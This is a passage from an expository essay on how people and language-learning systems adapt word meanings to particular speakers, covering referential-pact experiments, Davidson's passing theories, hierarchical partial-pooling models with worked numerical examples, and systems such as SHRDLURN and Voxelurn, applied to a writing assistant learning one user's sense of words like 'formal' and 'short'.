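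When listeners heard the old name, they found the object equally quickly whoever said it. But they were slower when the original speaker switched to "the silver pipe" than when the newcomer used that name. *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension* (Kronmüller and Barr, 2015), which reviews the experiment, puts the difference at about 286 milliseconds. Only 24 people took part, but the result makes sense. If your partner has been saying "the shiny cylinder" and then says "the silver pipe", you have reason to look for a different object. You don't have that reason when a newcomer says it, because the newcomer hasn't been using another name.

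Suppose Ana has asked for "formal" letters for months and one day asks for a "businesslike" one. The new word may mean she wants something different, and an assistant that knows her habits could ask. The same request from a new user would not suggest a change, but an assistant that ignores who is speaking would treat the two requests alike.

### Mrs Malaprop and Humpty Dumpty

The philosopher Donald Davidson took the idea much further in "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986). Mrs Malaprop says the title phrase in Richard Sheridan's play *The Rivals* when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her audience understands her, although no convention gives her words that meaning. Davidson asked what a speaker and a hearer must share for the hearer to understand.

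His answer relies on two theories in the hearer's mind. The prior theory is how the hearer is prepared to interpret this speaker before she speaks. It draws on anything the hearer knows about her, including how she has talked before. The passing theory is how the hearer actually interprets her words on this occasion. Mrs Malaprop's hearers expect "epitaphs" to mean inscriptions on tombs. When that makes no sense, they adjust, and she gets her meaning across because their passing theory is the one she intended them to use.

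Davidson argued that a speaker and listener need to share only the passing theory. He concluded that there is "no such thing as a language", if a language means a body of shared rules that people master in advance and then apply. Lewis's conventions may make communication easier, but on this account they aren't necessary.

Davidson did not think speakers can mean whatever they like. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "glory" to Alice and claims to mean "a nice knock-down argument". He can't expect her to work that out, so he can't seriously intend it. Similarly, if Ana asks for a "formal" letter and privately means a rhyming one, her assistant has done nothing wrong by writing prose. A personal meaning has to be one that the listener could work out from what the speaker has said and done.

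Michael Dummett replied in the same volume that words have meanings in a common language and that speakers hold themselves responsible to those meanings. This explains why Mrs Malaprop would be embarrassed to learn what "epitaphs" means, much as Burge's patient accepted the doctor's correction about arthritis. A learner can accept Dummett's point about what the word means and still need Davidson's account of how to find out what the speaker wants. A writing assistant should offer Mrs Malaprop epithets if she asks for flattering epitaphs for her niece.

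Davidson's argument also poses a problem for a permanent lexicon. A passing theory applies to one occasion, and the next sentence may need a different one. The assistant's notes on Ana would belong to its prior theory of her, and it would have to be ready to drop them whenever they led to a nonsensical reading of what she had just said.

### How likely is "probably"?

In the shapes game, a name either fits a card or doesn't, but feedback relies heavily on words of degree, such as "too long", "fairly formal" and "mostly fine". Two people can agree on the scale behind such a word but disagree about where on that scale the word starts to apply.

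Ilker Yildirim, Judith Degen and colleagues (2016) studied how people interpret "some" and "many" in *Talker-Specificity and Adaptation in Quantifier Interpretation*. They showed people bowls of candies and found that people differ in the quantities they link with each word. Other participants then saw a speaker describe bowls with amounts where people disagreed about which word fit, always in the same way. These participants came to expect that speaker's usage, and adjusted both to how often the speaker chose each word and to the quantities the speaker meant by it.

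In *I know what you're probably going to say* (2020), Sebastian Schuster and Judith Degen ran similar experiments with "might" and "probably". Participants saw a gumball machine with two colours of gumball and heard a speaker describe the chance of getting one colour. When the chance was about 60%, a cautious speaker said "might" and a confident speaker said "probably". After a short exposure, participants expected the speaker to keep talking this way. They also interpreted the words differently depending on the speaker, taking "probably" to suggest a higher chance from the cautious speaker than from the confident one.

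Listeners can learn this quickly because a single well-placed example is very informative. Suppose a speaker uses "probably" for any chance above a personal threshold $\theta$. A listener thinks that $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, and that speakers follow their own thresholds 90% of the time. The speaker then says "probably" about a 60% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her threshold is the lower one becomes

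$$P(\theta = 0.5 \mid \text{"probably"}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

A second example of the same kind raises it to about 99%. But if she says "probably" about a 95% chance, the listener learns nothing about which threshold she uses, because both thresholds allow it. Similarly, Ana's assistant could learn a lot from two letters close to her boundary for "formal" and very little from 20 that anyone would call formal.

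In *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* (2019), Schuster and Degen had people listen to two speakers who used uncertainty expressions differently. The listeners formed separate expectations for each speaker. Their expectations shifted considerably more when both speakers used the expressions in the same way. This suggests that listeners learn about the situation as well as the individual, and that what they hear from one speaker affects what they expect from the other.

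These findings are closer than tangram names to what a feedback learner needs. However, Schuster and Degen found that their model fitted the data best when it let listeners learn both a speaker's thresholds and her preference for particular words. A cautious speaker may think 60% is too low for "probably", or she may just like saying "might". Even when the gumballs are in plain view, her choice of words doesn't fully separate these explanations.

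### Do listeners expect old names from everyone?

Some psychologists think the naming experiments exaggerate the role of partners. Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar argued this in 2002, after an experiment in which listeners heard one speaker in the room and another on a recording. The recording played through headphones, so the speaker in the room couldn't have known which names it contained. Listeners found an object about 1,500 milliseconds faster when they had already heard a name for it. It made almost no difference which speaker had introduced the name, and the 50-millisecond gap between the two cases could easily have been chance.

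In another of their experiments, listeners got used to calling a car "the sportscar" and a flower "the carnation". They then saw the two together and heard the speaker begin to say "car". Many looked towards the carnation, because they expected the car to be called "the sportscar". The effect was about as strong with a new speaker who had never heard either name. Barr and Keysar concluded that listeners first connect a name with the object, and consult their knowledge of the speaker later, if they need to.

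Kronmüller and Barr then combined the data from ten eye-tracking experiments, including this one with headphones and Metzing and Brennan's. For each moment after a speaker began to talk, they calculated how much more likely listeners were to look at the correct object than at the others. The benefit of hearing the same speaker repeat a name peaked at about 450 milliseconds and was no longer reliable by 700. From about 800 milliseconds, a new name hindered listeners less when it came from a new speaker. The largest effect was that listeners did better with old names than with new ones, whoever was speaking.

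To measure how much of this depended on the partner, they compared the advantage of an old name over a new one when the original speaker talked, $X_{\text{same}}$, with its advantage when somebody else did, $X_{\text{diff}}$:

$$I = \frac{2X_{\text{same}}}{X_{\text{same}} + X_{\text{diff}}} - 1$$

The index $I$ is 0 if the speaker makes no difference and 1 if the old name helps only with the speaker who introduced it. It averaged 55% over the first 1.5 seconds, ranging from 44% to 67%. Kronmüller and Barr emphasise the remaining 45%, which common ground with a particular partner can't explain. But at 55%, the advantage of an old name with a new speaker is only about 29% of its advantage with the original one. The data therefore show a substantial expectation about speakers in general and a large one specific to the original speaker.

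Listeners might start from a model of a generic speaker who knows whatever the listener knows. An assistant with one shared meaning per word would similarly treat every user as a generic speaker. Young children seem to have expectations about both particular speakers and speakers in general. In a study that Kronmüller and Barr describe, children aged three to five were most confused when an adult switched to a new name for an object that the same adult had already named. But the children often protested at a new name even when it came from an adult who had never used the old one.

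### Voices, memory and the first second

The researchers also disagree about what the personal part consists of. Listeners may reason about what they and the speaker both know, or a familiar voice may remind them of the last time they heard that speaker use those words.

Some evidence favours memory over reasoning. In an experiment on personal names, people identified "Kevin" faster when they heard the name in a friend's voice than in a stranger's, even when the friend was quoting someone who didn't know the Kevin they both knew. Listeners who reasoned about the source of the message should have lost this advantage. Other results suggest that reasoning also plays a part. Listeners took more than 2,400 milliseconds to adjust to a new speaker's new name when they had to keep a string of digits in mind, compared with about 900 when they didn't.

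*Partner-specific adaptation in dialogue*, a 2009 review by Brennan and Hanna, defends the role of partners, arguing that recorded voices make a poor test because nobody can reach an agreement with a recording. When Brennan and Hanna reanalysed Metzing and Brennan's live experiment, they found a partner effect between 600 and 900 milliseconds. But Kronmüller and Barr point out that some live experiments have not found the effect and some recorded ones have.

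Kronmüller and Guerra (2020), in *Processing Speaker-Specific Information in Two Stages During the Interpretation of Referential Precedents*, propose that the speaker's voice or presence first acts as a cue to memory, and that the listener later reasons about what the speaker knows. They gave listeners descriptions that could be resolved only by considering who was speaking, and found that the speaker's identity made a difference at two separate moments. Barr et al. (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, still call the effect of common ground on real-time understanding controversial.

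Much of this dispute concerns the first second or so of listening. A writing assistant usually has Ana's whole message before it starts to reply, so it can consider her history from the beginning. The question of timing also doesn't apply to speakers, who changed their descriptions to suit the partner in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment. *Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences in the Production of Partner-Specific Referential Pacts* cites research finding that even four-year-olds keep to the names they have agreed with a particular playmate.

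The general part of the effect is a more serious problem for completely separate lexicons. People use what they have learned from one speaker to understand others. Pairs also come to share words even when each round brings new objects and they can't form a pact about any particular one. A learner that kept every user's words entirely apart would separate speakers more strictly than human listeners do.

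### The wrench that became a leg

Even with the same partner, people easily drop agreed names when their purpose changes. Ibarra and Tanenhaus asked nine pairs to build toy animals from oddly shaped pieces, without telling them at first what they were making. One pair called a piece "the wrench" while collecting pieces, then "the leg" once they began to assemble a lion, without stopping to discuss the change. Sixteen times during the experiment, a piece did not fit where a pair had expected, and each time the pair went back to the earlier name.

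In a second experiment, 15 pairs moved pictures of animals, some tangrams and some clip art, around a grid. A pair might call a tangram "the camel" for several turns and then uncover a clip-art camel. Speakers added a describing word to the name 19.6% of the time before the second animal appeared and 53.2% of the time afterwards, with phrases such as "the origami camel" and "the real camel". The number of times they had already used the plain name had no detectable effect on how often they added a describing word.

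That last result seems to conflict with Brennan and Clark's finding that repeated use makes a name harder to give up. With only 15 pairs, Ibarra and Tanenhaus could have missed a modest effect. Keeping the old name was also more likely to cause confusion in their study. "Pennyloafer" was still accurate after the other shoes had gone, but "the camel" became ambiguous once there were two. People may keep an agreed name while it still works and change it when it might mislead.

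Ibarra and Tanenhaus conclude that pacts are fluid, temporary agreements that depend on the task. The pairs' return to "the wrench" suggests that they hadn't forgotten the old pact, and "the origami camel" still contains the agreed word. But the results are evidence against a lexicon with one fixed entry per word for each user. If Ana wants no contractions in a formal complaint to her landlord, she may still want them in a formal toast at her sister's wedding. An assistant that stored the first meaning of "formal" for Ana and applied it everywhere would leave contractions out of the toast even if she wanted them.

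### From naming pictures to judging letters

The argument for personal meanings in feedback is that users will treat an assistant somewhat like a conversation partner. After a few weeks, Ana may stop explaining what she means by "formal" because she thinks she and the assistant have already settled it. If the assistant keeps using the dictionary meaning, her requests will get shorter while it interprets the word just as it did on the first day. The experiments make this risk plausible, since people shorten their descriptions and expect a familiar partner to understand them.

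The inference is weakest where it moves from naming things to judging them. In the shapes game, every description has a correct card. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark told pairs about any mistakes after each round, and pairs placed only 2.3% of the cards wrongly. Ana's assistant isn't told that it has matched 11 of her 12 standards for a letter. If it has learned a standard wrongly, she may correct the letter by hand and never mention it.

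A pact about a tangram also covers only one figure, which both partners can inspect. They can use the name "stair climber" successfully without agreeing on what else would count as one. A request for formality, however, has to apply to letters that nobody has written yet. Ana might approve one letter because it has no contractions, because it opens with "Dear Dr Lee" or because it avoids jokes. The assistant can't tell from her approval which of these features to keep in the next letter.

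Partners in these games have another advantage over a silent learner, because they settle on a meaning together. The matcher who asked about the diamond helped to make the description, and both partners knew when they had agreed on it. An assistant that adjusts its idea of "formal" after each rejected draft has no such agreement with Ana unless it shows her the new meaning.

The experiments are also short. The average pair in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's study spent about 13 minutes on all six rounds, and the second set took about 7 more. Experiments this short can't show whether a personal meaning learned that quickly would still fit the person's usage months later.

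The work on "some" and "probably" is closest to language feedback because it studies thresholds that differ between people. But the listeners in those experiments could see the bowl or the gumball machine while learning how the speaker talked. When Ana says that a letter isn't formal enough, the assistant can count the contractions and the words, but it can't see which of the two she was judging.

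## The case for a shared meaning adjusted for each user

An assistant can also start with the common meaning of "formal" and adjust it towards Ana's as she corrects its letters. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Complete pooling makes one estimate from everyone's feedback, while no pooling estimates each user's meaning from that user's feedback alone. Partial pooling also gives each user a separate estimate but draws it towards the group's average, strongly for a new user and less as that user gives more feedback.

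People seem to do something similar in conversation. Speakers who changed partners in the naming games went back to longer descriptions but kept some of the speed they had gained with the first partner. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this behaviour. The model describes how people learn words from each other, but a designer could use the same equations for an assistant that learns words from many users.

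### A belief about everyone and a lexicon for each partner

The model has two levels. The upper level, $\Theta$, describes how the community as a whole uses words. It includes how much people vary, since nearly everyone agrees on "dog", while a doctor can't count on a patient to know what "sclerotic aorta" means. The lower level, $\phi_k$, is the lexicon of one partner, $k$. The learner can't observe either level directly and has only $D_k$, the record of what partner $k$ has said and done. Bayes' rule connects them:

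$$P(\phi_k, \Theta \mid D_k) \propto P(D_k \mid \phi_k)\,P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)\,P(\Theta)$$

The left side is the learner's updated belief about the partner and the community together, and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". On the right, $P(\Theta)$ is the learner's belief about the community before meeting this partner. $P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)$ is the chance that a member of such a community would have this lexicon. $P(D_k \mid \phi_k)$ is the chance that someone with this lexicon would talk as partner $k$ did.

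Before a new partner has said anything, the learner treats them as a typical member of the community. After each exchange, the learner gives more weight to the lexicons that make the partner's words likely. In a naming game, the record of each round contains the object the speaker meant, the speaker's words and the object the listener chose. The learner assumes that speakers try to be informative without using more words than they need, so if a partner calls a figure "the skater", the learner infers that the partner's other names probably refer to something else.

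What the learner finds out about individuals also changes its belief about the community:

$$P(\Theta \mid D) = \int P(\phi, \Theta \mid D)\,d\phi$$

Here $D$ is the data from every partner so far, and $\phi$ stands for all their lexicons. The integral adds up the probabilities of all the lexicons the partners might have, which leaves a belief about only the community. One partner's name for a figure may be a personal quirk, but if several partners use the same name, the learner begins to expect it from strangers.

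In *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations*, Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues (2020) simulated this process with an earlier version of the model. A simulated listener spent four rounds with each of several partners, who all used the same word for the same object. With the first partner, the listener started at chance accuracy (50%) and improved quickly. With the second partner, the listener's expectations fell back almost to where they had started. With the fourth partner, it started at about 75%.

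The two levels also protect the community's meaning from unusual speakers. If a child calls a ball "dog", the learner can attribute this to the child's own lexicon and still expect other people to use "dog" for dogs.

Partners may also change how they talk, so the model gives recent rounds more influence. Write $d_{T-\tau}$ for what happened $\tau$ rounds before the latest round, $T$. Then

$$\log P(D_k \mid \phi_k) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T} \beta^{\tau} \log P(d_{T-\tau} \mid \phi_k)$$

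where $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old evidence fades. Hawkins and colleagues print $\beta^\tau$ as a multiplier on each probability, but a constant multiplier would cancel out of Bayes' rule, so the discount has to apply to the logarithm. In their simulations $\beta$ was 0.8. At that value, a round from five rounds ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. The weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on never add up to more than 5, so even a very long history has no more influence than five fresh rounds.

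### Groups of four with changing partners

To test the model, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 people and divided them into 23 networks of four. Each person played a naming game with the other three members in turn, typing in a chat box. Each network used one of three sets of four tangrams throughout. A pair played 16 rounds, so each tangram came up four times, and the partners swapped roles after every four rounds. A coloured avatar reminded players who their current partner was.

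The model predicts that descriptions will get shorter with each partner, become longer when the partner changes, and start a little shorter with each new partner than with the last. All three things happened. Converted from the logarithmic scale of the analysis, the results are roughly as follows:

| Comparison | Change in length of description |
|---|---|
| Each repetition with the same partner | 17% shorter |
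| First repetition with a new partner, compared with the last one with the old partner | 54% longer |
| First description for each new partner, compared with the first for the previous one | 18% shorter |

At these rates, a 20-word description would shrink to about 11 words with the first partner and start at 16 or 17 with the second, so roughly a third of the reduction would carry over to the second partner. Listeners' accuracy fell when partners changed, but their odds of choosing correctly at the start of a pairing rose by about 77% with each new partner.

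People who weren't currently playing together also came to use more of the same words, although they might have started with different names. Simulated players who pooled everything did not go back to longer descriptions with a new partner, while those who pooled nothing started with equally long descriptions for every partner. Only partial pooling consistently produced both the return to longer descriptions and the gradual improvement.

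Hawkins and colleagues point out that each network settled on its own names for the tangrams, which practice alone would not explain. This is good evidence that some word meanings carried over from one partner to the next. Practice could still account for some of the shortening, even if people kept a separate lexicon for each partner, because people get better at describing tangrams whoever is listening. A designer who wanted to copy the rate of transfer would need to know how much of the shortening came from shared meanings and how much from practice, which the evidence doesn't show.

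### How many words is "short"?

A numerical example shows what a learner gains from the pull towards the average. The users of a writing assistant mean different lengths by "short", and these lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 150 words and a standard deviation of 60. People also react to the topic, their mood or a single clumsy paragraph, so each piece of feedback indicates the user's own meaning with a random error, which has a standard deviation of 120 words. The 2020 version of the model has the same form, with a bell curve for the community's value and another, centred on that value, for each partner's.

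The usual measure of success is the expected squared error, which is the squared gap between the learner's estimate and the user's real meaning, averaged over users. Complete pooling uses 150 words for everyone, so its error stays at $60^2$, or 3,600. No pooling averages the user's own $n$ signals and has an error of $14{,}400/n$. Partial pooling combines the two sources of information, and its error is

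$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{3{,}600} + \frac{n}{14{,}400}}$$

| Signals from the user | Complete pooling | No pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 14,400 | 2,880 |
| 4 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 16 | 3,600 | 900 | 720 |

A private lexicon needs four signals to match the shared meaning's accuracy. Partial pooling is more accurate than both from the first signal. Its typical error is about 54 words after one signal, 42 after four and 27 after 16.

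If a user's $n$ signals average $\bar{y}$ words, the learner's estimate is

$$\frac{n}{n+4}\,\bar{y} + \frac{4}{n+4}\times 150$$

A user whose four signals average 60 words therefore gets an estimate of 105, halfway between those signals and the group's average. The group's average counts for as much as four signals because the variance of the noise, 14,400, is four times the variance between users, 3,600. If users' meanings had a standard deviation of only 20 words, the group's average would count for 36 signals, and if the standard deviation were 120, it would count for one. If users hardly differ on what "gluten-free" means, a learner of this kind would keep it close to its common meaning, but it would let "short" become personal quickly.

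But the developer has to know how much users differ. If they assume a standard deviation of 20 when it is really 60, that user's estimate will move only from 150 to 141. Discounting old feedback also limits the adjustment. With $\beta$ at 0.8, a user's whole history counts as much as five signals at most, so the estimate can never move more than five-ninths of the way to what the user means. This discount may be sensible for a game that lasts a few minutes, but it would suit an assistant poorly if Ana's meaning stays the same for years.

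Partial pooling also keeps the most talkative users from skewing the shared meaning for everyone else. Suppose 100 users have each given four signals that average 150 words, and then one enthusiast gives 400 signals that average 60. If the learner pools all 800 signals, the shared meaning of "short" drops from 150 words to 105. If it estimates each person's meaning first and then the group's, the shared meaning drops only to about 148.

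However, the figures in the table are averages over all users. Partial pooling pulls each person's estimated meaning towards the average, which helps most people but can make the estimate less accurate for those furthest from it. For example, someone who means 30 words by "short" is two standard deviations from the average. After four signals, partial pooling has an expected squared error of 4,500 for this person, compared with 3,600 for a private lexicon. The private lexicon is still more accurate for them after 16 signals.

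The model also cannot represent a user's mistake about what a word means. A user who kept approving spelt in "gluten-free" recipes would eventually teach it that the word permits spelt, as would happen with a private lexicon. For words on which users defer to experts, a designer would have to add a rule that no amount of personal feedback can change the meaning.

### When the average suits nobody

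If half of the users mean 90 words by "short" and the other half mean 210, the average is still 150 and the standard deviation is still 60, so the errors in the table don't change. But no user means 150 words, so the assistant's first letter will be 60 words too long for half of them and 60 words too short for the rest.

The same thing can happen with "formal". If half the users share Ana's meaning and half share Ben's, an assistant that starts from the average will make everyone's letters moderately longer, so Ana's will still have padding and Ben's will still be too short.

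A better model for this community has clusters. The learner keeps two shared meanings, works out which group a user probably belongs to, and starts from that group's meaning. In the example, the probability that a user belongs to the 90-word group is

$$P(\text{90-word group}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,n(\bar{y}-150)/120}}$$

For the user whose four signals average 60 words, this is about 95%. The learner's estimate becomes about 96 words, compared with 105 from ordinary partial pooling. The advantage of using clusters grows with more feedback. After one signal, the two methods have almost the same expected squared error. After four, the error is about 1,620 with clusters and 1,800 without, and after 16 it is about 250 with clusters and 720 without.

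Even with clusters, the assistant doesn't know before any feedback whether a new user wants a letter of about 90 words or about 210. A guess of 150 still has the lowest expected squared error, but it suits nobody. Squared error is a poor guide here because a user may reject a letter that is 60 words off as well as one that is 120 words off. The assistant would do better to ask which of the two lengths the user wants.

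The two groups can also be hard to detect. With this much noise, a chart of all the individual signals has a single hump around 150. Two humps appear only if the developer averages each user's signals first and charts only users who have given more than four signals.

Hawkins and colleagues note that their model can include an extra level between the community and the individual, with a hidden variable for each partner's sub-community. But people belong to several sub-communities at once. Hawkins and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that the same person talks differently to psychologists, old school friends and children. An assistant might therefore need to assign Ana to one group when she writes to a court and another when she writes a toast. Each extra group also divides the data further, and the average for a group with few members is unreliable.

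### How far one agreement should spread

The examples so far treat each word separately. If Ana turns out to use "formal" strictly, a learner also has to decide whether to change its estimate of what she means by "businesslike", or its guess about letters unlike any she has judged.

Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested how far an agreement on names for some objects extends to others. They analysed 151 pairs of people, using figures from a collection of more than 1,000 tangrams. First, each person described 20 figures alone. The two partners then played a naming game with ten different figures, five of them shown five times each and five shown once. Finally, they described the original 20 figures for each other, without any feedback. Each figure in the game resembled two of the original 20, so a pair might agree on a name for one walking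 man and later have to describe another.

The partners' descriptions of figures they had never discussed became more alike. Their similarity in meaning, on a measure that equals 1 for identical texts, rose by 0.03 (95% credible interval 0.02 to 0.03). The increase seemed slightly larger for figures that resembled the ones they had discussed repeatedly. Ji and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 15.5 in favour of that difference, but its credible interval included zero.

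That weak difference makes the main result harder to interpret. Partners discussed even the comparison figures once, and no pairs described the figures twice without playing in between. People also wrote the first descriptions alone and the second for a partner. Some of the increase could therefore come from practice or writing for an audience rather than from the agreements.

Similarity between figures had a clearer effect. The more a new figure looked like one from the game, the more a person's description of it resembled their description from the game. The relationship was curved, with the largest effects for close matches. Agreement between partners increased by about the same amount for easy-to-name and hard-to-name figures.

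For a feedback learner, the most direct lesson concerns unseen letters. If Ana has rejected a cover letter as too informal, the learner should expect a similar verdict on another cover letter and be much less sure about a condolence note. Applying the result to her other words takes a further step, because the experiment varied the objects and not the words. A designer could measure whether users who differ from the average on one word also differ on another. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their differences and both words vary equally between users, the learner should shift its estimate for the second word by

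$$\rho \times (\text{shift in the first word})$$

The user whose "short" moved from 150 to 105 words has a shift of −45 words. If the correlation between "short" and "brief" is 0.8, the estimate for "brief" should fall by 36 words before the user has ever said "brief". If the correlation between "short" and "simple" is 0.1, the estimate for "simple" should fall by less than 5 words. Ji and colleagues found an increase of only 0.03, which is a reason to start with small shifts.

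### Private and shared languages for moving blocks

Two early systems tried private and shared languages with real users. The first was SHRDLURN, a game that Wang, Liang and Manning (2016) presented in *Learning Language Games through Interaction*. A player had to turn one arrangement of coloured blocks into another by typing instructions to a computer that started with no vocabulary. The computer listed the arrangements that might result, most likely first, and learned from the player's choice when they scrolled to the correct one. Each of the 100 players taught it a private language from scratch.

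Most players used some form of English, but one taught the computer Polish and five invented their own languages. The players typed 10,223 instructions and picked a result for 8,874 of them. On those, the computer's first guess was right 33.8% of the time on average, and 52.8% for the ten best players. Another 22 players taught it no real language and finished mostly by scrolling. Successful players tended to use words consistently, and many adapted to the computer, for example by dropping "the", so the computer also partly shaped the private languages.

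The computer also learned faster from careful players if it assumed that different instructions probably meant different things. Without this assumption, after learning "remove red", it would tend to remove red blocks when the player typed "remove cyan". The assumption raised accuracy from 48.6% to 52.8% for the ten best players, but only from 33.3% to 33.8% across all players. It is less useful for people who use several words for the same thing.

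A year later, *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) took the opposite approach with Voxelurn, a single system that all users taught while building three-dimensional structures from small cubes. Voxelurn started with a small programming language, and users added phrases by defining them in words it could already interpret. One user could define "add palm tree" as a series of steps, and everyone else could then use the phrase.

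Seventy people passed a qualifying task, and 42 of them then built whatever they liked. Over three days, users produced 230 structures and 2,495 definitions. Of the last 10,000 accepted instructions, 85.9% used language that users had taught the system. Later users benefited from what earlier users had taught it, which could not happen in SHRDLURN.

Voxelurn still adapted to individual users. It kept track of who had written each definition and whose definitions each user tended to accept, and used this to choose between possible interpretations. Two people could therefore type the same phrase and get different first guesses. One user had defined many phrases as single short words, and the system learned to give that person's definitions less weight. This is close to partial pooling, with shared meanings and adjustments for each user.

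The designers also prevented anyone from redefining the original programming language. Otherwise, a word like "red" could come to mean many different colours, and that ambiguity could spread into other definitions. The hierarchical model has no rule of this kind to protect the meaning of "gluten-free".

The two sets of figures can't be used to judge which approach is better, because one measures how often the computer guessed correctly and the other measures how often people chose to use taught phrases. Voxelurn also had a working language from the start and received explicit definitions, which are much more informative than a choice from a list. Sharing definitions didn't make the core language unnecessary, either. In *Precise but Natural Specification for Robot Tasks* (2018), which applied the method to robots, participants who could use other people's definitions still gave an average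 of 54 commands in the core language and 51 in the taught language.

### What to share between users

In *The Fast and the Flexible*, Leonandya, Hupkes and colleagues (2018) used the recorded SHRDLURN games to test whether a shared starting point helps. They first trained a neural network on artificial instructions for moving blocks, then let it adapt to each player. It reached about 23% accuracy, compared with 13.5% for a network without the first training. The original system, which had hand-written knowledge of the possible actions, reached 33%.

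Most of the benefit came from knowledge of the task rather than of word meanings. The network did slightly better when the researchers kept the part that moved the blocks and erased the part that read the instructions. When they scrambled the words of the artificial language before training, accuracy was still 20.7%. But that language had only 88 instructions, and players could use any language they liked. Shared word meanings should help much more when users all speak ordinary English. A current language model also starts with extensive knowledge of common usage, so its designer has to decide how much each user's feedback should change the model.

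Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, built a system with this kind of starting point. They began with a neural network trained to caption photographs, and 57 people described pictures to it. Each person saw four similar photographs, such as four cats, and described each one six times. The network had to pick the right photograph and adjusted itself after every description. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 93% (guessing would give 25%). A copy that did not adapt stayed only slightly above chance on the same descriptions.

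The network's designers also had to stop it from forgetting ordinary English while it learned one person's phrases. They added a penalty for changing how it captioned unrelated photographs, which works like the pull towards the group in partial pooling. With the penalty, the network still learned the person's descriptions, and its accuracy on other sets of pictures fell by 2% rather than 10%.

This system adapts a shared starting network to each user but doesn't update that network with what it learns, so nothing learned from the first 56 people improved its first guess for the last person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a second, slower stage of training that would update the starting network from its adapted copies, so that the next user would start with a network that had already learned phrases common to many users.

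## How often one word hides two meanings, and what has followed

An assistant that adjusts a shared meaning for each user needs an estimate of how much users differ. In the example with "short", the group's average counted for as much as 36 signals if users varied little, but only one if they varied a lot. Psychologists have tried to measure this variation for ordinary nouns and have found more than most speakers expect.

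### Is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?

Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, studied ten animals and ten American politicians. They gave each of 1,799 people one target word, such as "finch", and 36 questions about it, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People answered every question twice and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

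People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two different people agreed only 50% of the time. If everyone had the same concept of a finch and answers differed only through carelessness, two people would agree about as often as one person repeats their own answer.

That 50% is odd, because when a question has only two possible answers, the chance that two randomly chosen people agree is never below 50%. Marti and colleagues report averages as low as 33% for single words, so they probably calculated something other than simple agreement. The real gap between people may be smaller than the two percentages suggest.

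Their estimate of how many concepts people have doesn't depend on that figure. It comes from a clustering method that sorts people into groups with similar answers, without fixing the number of groups in advance. The method starts with a preference for few groups, as if people arrived one at a time and usually joined a group that already existed. After $n$ people have arrived, the next one acts with these probabilities:

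$$P(\text{join a group of } x \text{ people}) = \frac{x}{n+1}, \qquad P(\text{start a new group}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The method then weighs this preference against how well the groups predict people's answers. Marti and colleagues set the expected noise so that two members of the same group agree 88% of the time, which means ordinary inconsistency alone does not create a new group.

With about 90 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The method's starting preference alone would produce about five groups among 90 people, so the lowest count is weak evidence. But they got similar results with a starting point that treats every possible grouping as equally likely, which alone would produce more than 25 groups. The counts therefore seem to come mainly from people's answers.

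To estimate how many groups exist in the whole population, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If many groups in a sample have only one member, the sample has probably missed others. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$S + \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where $S$ is the number of groups found, $n$ is the number of people, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of groups with one and two members. Suppose 90 people fall into 12 groups, of which four have one member and two have two. The formula adds about four unseen groups, for a total of 16. With a refined version, Marti and colleagues conclude that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns, though the estimates for single words run from about 5 to 50.

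The chance that two randomly chosen people share the same variant was roughly 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. This is more useful to a designer than the number of variants, because even thirty variants would matter little if 95% of people shared one of them.

People had little idea of this. They guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Even when hardly anyone shared their answer, most thought they were in the majority. Their guesses rose only for questions on which more than about 80% of people agreed. Someone with an unusual meaning for a word will therefore rarely sense that it is unusual, which helps explain how such differences stay hidden.

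### Different associations, same penguin

These results are limited because the ten to thirty variants are differences in how people think about an animal, which need not change what its name refers to. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still point to the same birds at the zoo. If both asked a robot to photograph the penguins, one grounding of "penguin" would work equally well for them.

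In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues tested words closer to those people use in feedback, asking 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about 105 adjectives, such as "Is a finch smart?" People again answered consistently, repeating 86% of their answers, and again fell into several groups for each word. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have disagreed about the meaning of the adjective rather than about the animal. Disagreement about adjectives would matter more for a feedback learner than disagreement about animals, because users often criticize writing with words like "graceful".

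Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, tested whether people communicate less well when they judge similarity differently. Some people judge similarity mainly by category, so they group a penguin with a chicken, while others give more weight to things like habitat. They measured this tendency and had 48 people write three clues for each of 20 words, which another 154 people tried to guess. Guessers did better when their tendency was closer to the clue writer's, but the effect was small, its confidence interval reached zero, and it appeared only in pairs who both relied heavily on categories. The guessers couldn't ask questions, so ordinary conversation might remove even this small effect.

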